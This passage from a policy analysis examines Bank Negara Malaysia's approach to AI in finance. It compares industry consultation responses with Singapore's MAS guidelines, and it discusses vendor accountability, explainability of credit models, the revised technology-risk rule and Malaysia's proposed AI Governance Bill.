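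Some AI uses involve no individual customer. For example, a bank might rely on a model to forecast how much cash it needs, and a bad forecast could leave it short in a crisis. No firm in BNM's 2024 survey relied on AI this way, but BNM would supervise more closely if AI were widely used in critical functions or in place of human decisions, whether or not it was customer-facing. BNM would therefore probably resist ASIFMA's narrow scope.

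ASIFMA is right that internal tools can lead to pointless paperwork. A bank gains little from writing a full risk assessment for a chatbot that tells staff how to book leave. But proportionality already deals with this, because BNM can include the chatbot in principle and expect almost nothing of the bank that uses it.

MAS opened its consultation on 13 November 2025, less than four weeks after ASIFMA had cited Singapore to BNM as a model. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, MAS intended the proposed guidelines to complement its earlier principles. ASIFMA had therefore described those principles correctly, but they were about to become only part of Singapore's approach. ASIFMA's reply to MAS in January 2026 was softer than its reply to BNM. It still wanted light treatment for tools such as IT helpdesk bots, but it wrote that whether a tool is internal or client-facing should inform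 a risk assessment and "not automatically determine it".

Tan reports that the final guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and are not generally limited to customer-facing uses. Firms are to decide how to meet them based on the nature and scale of their AI use. ASIFMA had more success on timing. It had asked MAS to consider a longer transition than the proposed 12 months, or a phased start. According to Digital Policy Alert, the sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities a year later.

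BNM could still choose a narrower scope than Singapore's without adding work for banks that meet Singapore's. But it can no longer cite Singapore to justify that choice. A narrower scope would also save less work for firms that operate in both countries, since they will have to assess internal systems for MAS anyway.

### Who answers for a vendor's model

On vendors, ASIFMA drew on its experience in India, where the securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, had proposed AI guidelines in June 2025. ASIFMA told BNM that it had challenged three of the proposed requirements: that market participants take sole responsibility for third-party AI, be able to explain a model's logic in full, and remove bias from datasets.

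ASIFMA argued against making banks solely responsible for AI systems they do not fully control. A bank that rents access to a language model did not choose the training data, cannot inspect the model's inner workings and may not know when the vendor changes the model. ASIFMA wanted banks and vendors to share accountability, and praised the EU's AI Act for distinguishing between providers and deployers of AI systems. It later suggested to MAS that the division of responsibility depend on the arrangement, since a bank running a model on its own computers controls far more than one using a finished service over the internet.

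Control is a good basis for dividing costs between a bank and its vendor, but a worse one for deciding whom a customer or regulator can hold to account. A rejected borrower has a relationship with the bank and probably none with the model's developer, which may be in another country and outside BNM's jurisdiction. The bank can take full responsibility to the borrower and still recover its losses from the vendor, but only if it can negotiate a decent contract. A small Malaysian insurer has little bargaining power against one of the world's largest technology companies. ASIFMA's complaint is strong for such firms, but excusing them from responsibility would leave their customers with the problem.

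BNM's existing rules on senior managers and service providers already suggest that the bank is accountable. MAS took a similar position. Its guidelines hold firms accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists managing the risks of third-party AI as one of the four main expectations.

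It remains unclear how far down the supply chain a bank must look. ASIFMA asked MAS to separate AI that a firm buys from AI that a supplier uses in its own work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model can test it on past loans, but it may not know if its law firm uses AI to help draft a contract. ASIFMA's distinction is sensible for deciding how much checking to do, and BNM could adopt it while still holding the bank responsible for the result.

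### How much explanation a firm can demand

ASIFMA's objection to full explainability is stronger. Vendors treat the workings of their models as trade secrets, so a rule requiring firms to explain a model's complete logic could stop those firms from using many of the best models. ASIFMA proposed post-hoc explanation instead, which means working out afterwards what influenced a decision.

One common way to explain a credit decision is to change an applicant's details and see how the result changes. Suppose a model gives an applicant with one year of credit history an 80% chance of repaying, and the bank's cut-off is 85%. The bank runs the application again with a 10% higher income, and the score barely moves. It then tries six years of credit history, and the score rises to 88%. The bank can now tell the applicant that their short credit history counted against them.

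This is useful to the applicant, and the bank can do it without seeing inside the model, provided the vendor lets it run altered applications. But it does not show whether the model is right to mark down applicants with short credit histories. The altered application may also be unrealistic. Almost no 20-year-old has six years of credit history, so the model may have learned nothing reliable about such applicants. An auditor would need other evidence, such as how the model's past predictions compared with what borrowers did.

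ASIFMA and ACCA agree that nobody can fully explain some models, but they draw different conclusions. ASIFMA said regulators should accept partial explanations, and it told MAS that monitoring a model's outputs may sometimes be appropriate. ACCA argued that opacity makes auditing difficult and hinders accountability, which was part of its case for AI-specific rules. The two positions are compatible if the amount of opacity allowed depends on how a model is used. For example, BNM could accept output monitoring for a model that sorts emails but require a reason for each loan that a model refuses.

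ASIFMA pointed out that a firm using someone else's language model cannot meet the third Indian requirement, removing bias from datasets. It preferred monitoring and mitigation, which is workable because a bank can compare how a model treats different groups without seeing the training data. However, monitoring reveals unfairness only after the model has produced results, so for lending, a bank would need to run the comparison on past applications before the model makes any live decisions.

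ASIFMA was more open to specific guidance on what firms owe customers. It asked MAS to clarify what firms must disclose when they use AI in customer-facing processes and what form a redress channel should take. It also told BNM that firms should offer people with limited digital skills, such as some older customers, an opt-out from AI or a non-AI alternative. BNM's principles leave open whether a rejected applicant can have a person review the decision. An opt-out of this kind would give at least some customers that choice.

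## What Malaysian authorities did after the consultation

BNM had not publicly settled these disagreements by December 2026. Web and news searches on 6 December, nearly fourteen months after the consultation closed, found no exposure draft, policy document or feedback statement from BNM specifically on AI. The searches could have missed a private letter to the firms BNM supervises, but they probably would have found a proposed rule open to public comment, because law firms and newspapers routinely report on such proposals.

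It is hard to infer BNM's intentions from the delay, because the time it takes to turn a discussion paper into rules has varied widely. BNM was also working on other projects, including open finance. Firms had until 1 March 2026 to comment on its open finance draft, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners. Meanwhile, BNM finished revising its main technology rule, and the government began consulting on a national AI law that would also apply to banks.

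### The revised rule on technology risk

According to EY's *Enhancing cybersecurity posture in the financial industry*, BNM published the exposure draft of the revised RMiT in November 2024. That was nine months before the AI paper, so the revision was already under way when the AI consultation began, although the final version came out soon after it. BNM had almost finished the revision by the time ACCA asked for an AI component in RMiT.

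The board's duties, as reproduced by Secure Controls Framework, refer to "emerging technology" but not to AI. BNM also left the AI paper off the list of documents that firms must read alongside RMiT. This omission is weak evidence of BNM's thinking because a discussion paper contains no requirements.

The revision extended RMiT to non-bank merchant acquirers, which process card payments for shops, and certain firms that handle money transfers, if they have at least 5% of their market in Malaysia by value or volume, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bank Negara Malaysia revises policy document on Risk Management in Technology* (2026). In March 2026 BNM issued separate technology requirements for payment firms, including non-bank issuers of electronic money and licensed money services businesses. These take effect on 12 March 2027, according to Skrine's *Bank Negara issues Policy Document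 on Technology Requirements for Payment Services Regulatees*.

Much of the revision is about keeping services running. Firms must plan their capacity, detect when a service is getting worse, and measure how many customers an outage affects, according to PwC's *Updates to the Risk Management in Technology policy document* (2025). For services that customers cannot easily replace, firms need stand-in processing by 30 September 2027. This backup handles transactions while the main system is down, and PwC advises including fraud controls in it. A bank that screens every transfer with a vendor's AI model would therefore need another way to screen them if the model also went down.

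The new vendor rules also help with some AI problems. Contracts must require vendors to disclose incidents immediately and say when they will fix them. Firms must also adopt controls on their software supply chain, including a list of the components in each product, so that they can find components with known security flaws. A bank could use this list to find an outdated component in a vendor's credit-scoring product, but not to check whether the training data included enough people with little credit history. If the vendor updates the model and the bank starts approving 50% of applicants instead of 60%, the vendor may not regard the update as an incident unless the contract defines it as one, because there has been no crash or break-in.

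The fraud provisions have the most direct effect on how firms use AI. Lim and Foong (2026) write in *The next phase of RMiT*, an article for the consultancy Capco, that BNM now expects firms to use behavioural analytics, device profiling and the detection of mule accounts (accounts used to move stolen money). Machine learning is a common way to spot unusual behaviour among millions of transactions, so the revision may push firms towards AI without mentioning it, although they could do some of this work with hand-written rules.

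PwC adds that firms must continuously review their fraud models. For these models, this addresses the problem of RMiT requiring reviews of technology policies only every three years. But a model can get better at catching new scams while wrongly blocking more customers, so a useful review would measure both detection and wrongful blocks.

Boards must now also identify critical technology functions and how these depend on one another. Directors must receive regular updates on technology risk, which PwC describes as a standing agenda item, and take part in cybersecurity training. These duties should make it easier for a board to ask where the firm relies on AI, but they don't require it to ask whether a lending model is fair.

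BNM's penalties show a similar emphasis. Lim and Foong report that it has recently punished firms for long outages of online banking and cash machines, slow recovery, and weak security controls. None of the failings they describe involves a biased or inaccurate model. They link the growth of AI to higher expectations for governing emerging technology. But the requirements they cite concern ageing software, security vulnerabilities and patches, so meeting them makes an AI system safer to run but does not improve its decisions.

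This emphasis matches the industry's concerns. Cyber risk was financial institutions' top concern in BNM's Financial Stability Review for the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Cyber risk remains a top concern for financial institutions in 2026* (2026). On 19 December 2025, BNM also published a discussion paper on operational resilience, the ability to keep important services running through a disruption. This matters for AI because a bank that rents a model can lose access to it when the vendor's service fails. The binding requirements on vendors are still those in RMiT and the outsourcing policy.

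### The governor's speech of July 2026

BNM's fullest public statement on AI after the consultation was Ghaffour's speech at an Asian Institute of Chartered Bankers (AICB) conference on 8 July 2026. He spoke about accountability and explainability, and told boards that AI "should not sit at the margins as a technology project". He wanted them to treat it as a question of governance and of where to spend the firm's capital, with measurable benefits and a defined risk appetite.

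A speech imposes no duties, so BNM could not penalise a board merely for leaving AI off its agenda. It could act against a board that had not approved a technology risk appetite, because RMiT requires that approval. Boards can still use the speech as a guide to what supervisors may ask.

Ghaffour also said that responses to the discussion paper showed AI adoption was accelerating, and that more than 70% of financial service providers had at least one AI application. That figure does not show growth, because the share was already above 70% among both banks and insurers in the 2024 survey. The responses may contain better evidence, but he gave no figures from them.

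Other surveys from the period suggest that many firms were using AI without relying on it heavily. A report by FIDE Forum, a body for directors of financial institutions, and the consultancy Accenture found that only 17% of the financial institutions surveyed had successfully scaled strategic AI projects, according to The Sun's *Coordinated approach to AI governance* (2026). No insurer surveyed had done so, even though insurers were ahead of banks in BNM's count of firms with at least one AI application. Accenture sells help with such projects, so it has a commercial interest in finding that firms have not scaled them.

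A 2025 AICB survey found that 57% of financial institutions were still in the early stages of adoption, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Banking sector must continue investing in people, says AICB chairman* (2026). In the same survey, 62% said the main barrier to closing skills gaps was that technology was outpacing their workers' abilities.

These findings give BNM some reason not to hurry. However, neither survey directly measured the use of AI in critical functions, which BNM had given as an example of a reason for new requirements.

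Ghaffour announced no AI rule. He said BNM would neither restrict innovation too early nor leave it unchecked, and that in practice this included "providing clearer regulatory expectations". This was the closest he came to promising guidance, and he did not say what form it would take or when BNM would issue it. He also said BNM was preparing a Financial Sector Blueprint for 2027 to 2030 with the industry and government. The blueprint would be a natural place to say whether BNM plans AI rules, but he did not say it would address this.

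### The national AI bill

Two days after the speech, the National AI Office (NAIO) opened a consultation on an AI Governance Bill. The science ministry had published national guidelines on AI governance and ethics in September 2024, but these were voluntary. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), the bill would create Malaysia's first comprehensive AI law, and NAIO saw a risk that relying on separate rules for each sector would lead to inconsistent standards.

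The digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had said in the first half of 2026 that this would not take powers away from sector regulators. The Sun reported him as saying that BNM and others would continue to supervise their own industries while NAIO set broader standards for how organisations develop AI. A permanent agency, AI Malaysia Berhad, has since replaced NAIO, and its responsibilities include AI governance and a new AI safety institute, according to AI Malaysia. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched the agency on 28 July 2026. The bill consultation closed three days later.

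The bill's timetable has slipped. In November 2025 Gobind said drafting was nearly complete and that a wider package of AI legislation would go to the Cabinet in June 2026, according to Skrine's *Malaysia to introduce comprehensive legal framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 Rahmat Lim & Partners expected the government to table the bill that year. By October the expected date was early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The bill was still a proposal in late November.

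### What the bill would change for banks

NAIO proposed a central AI authority that could appoint "sectoral leads" and delegate powers to them. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* gives BNM as an example of a possible sectoral lead for finance. BNM seems an obvious choice, since a sectoral lead would need legal authority, technical expertise and the capacity to govern, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Sectoral leads could write guidelines and codes of practice for their industries, so BNM might write AI-specific guidance under the new law even if it never adds an AI chapter to RMiT.

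Even if BNM kept its own rules technology-neutral, the bill would also give banks separate legal duties that applied only to AI. They would have to show "due regard" for human dignity, transparency and explainability, accountability, safety and security, and data governance. This means actively applying the principles in proportion to what the system does and whom it could affect. BNM's seven principles overlap with most of these. Fairness is a separate principle for BNM, but NAIO's proposal treats it mainly as something that depends on good data.

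The principle of human dignity may matter most to a rejected loan applicant. Under this principle, organisations must not put important decisions entirely beyond human review. If refusing a loan counts as an important decision, a bank would need a way for a person to review the refusal. But the bank's duty is only to have due regard for the principle, which is weaker than a right for the applicant to demand a review.

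Several disagreements between BNM's respondents would come up again under the bill. ASIFMA wanted BNM to apply its principles only to customer-facing AI, but NAIO proposed to exempt only personal use and national defence or security, so its proposal would cover a bank's internal tools. NAIO also proposed a definition of AI based on functions that "resemble human cognitive functions", such as prediction, which could include an old statistical scorecard. NAIO asked whether sectors need common definitions, and if Parliament adopts one, BNM will have less reason to write its own.

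NAIO's approach to vendors is closer to what ASIFMA wanted. It distinguishes developers, who shape what a system can do, from deployers, who decide how to use it, and holds each accountable according to how much control it has. A bank that uses a vendor's scoring model as supplied would be a deployer. If it adapted the model to its own loans or built it into a larger system, it could also be a developer. The bill would cover any system used by a deployer established in Malaysia, even if the model were hosted abroad.

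The proposed risk tiers fit finance less well. NAIO would ban AI developed or used with intent to cause harm, put stricter duties on systems that risk causing harm unintentionally, and treat the rest as low-risk. It listed four harms as a starting point: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and a breach of any written law. A creditworthy person whom a model wrongly turns down suffers none of the first three. The model could therefore count as low-risk, unlike in the EU, unless the refusal also risks breaking a law or the government adds to the list.

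A chatbot for bank staff might count as high-risk because it could reveal customers' account details and so breach banking secrecy law. NAIO would also consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it is reversible, which could keep a well-protected chatbot out of the higher tier. These factors would not help the loan applicant if a wrongful refusal did not count as harm. BNM issues policy documents such as RMiT under powers in the Financial Services Act 2013 and related statutes, so a breach of its fair treatment policy might count as a breach of written law, but the bill would need to make this clear.

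Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses and unexpected effects. This could cover more than outages, though it also depends on what counts as harm. NAIO proposed to connect the system to similar reporting channels that sector regulators already run, and to allow AI sandboxes that use the regulators' existing facilities. BNM's sandbox could be used this way.

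In Parliament on 24 November 2026, Gobind repeated the plan to avoid duplicate reporting, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). He said the government would coordinate with the ministries responsible for health and for women, family and community development. His examples of risk were AI companions and chatbots that children might become emotionally dependent on. The Xinhua article does not mention finance.
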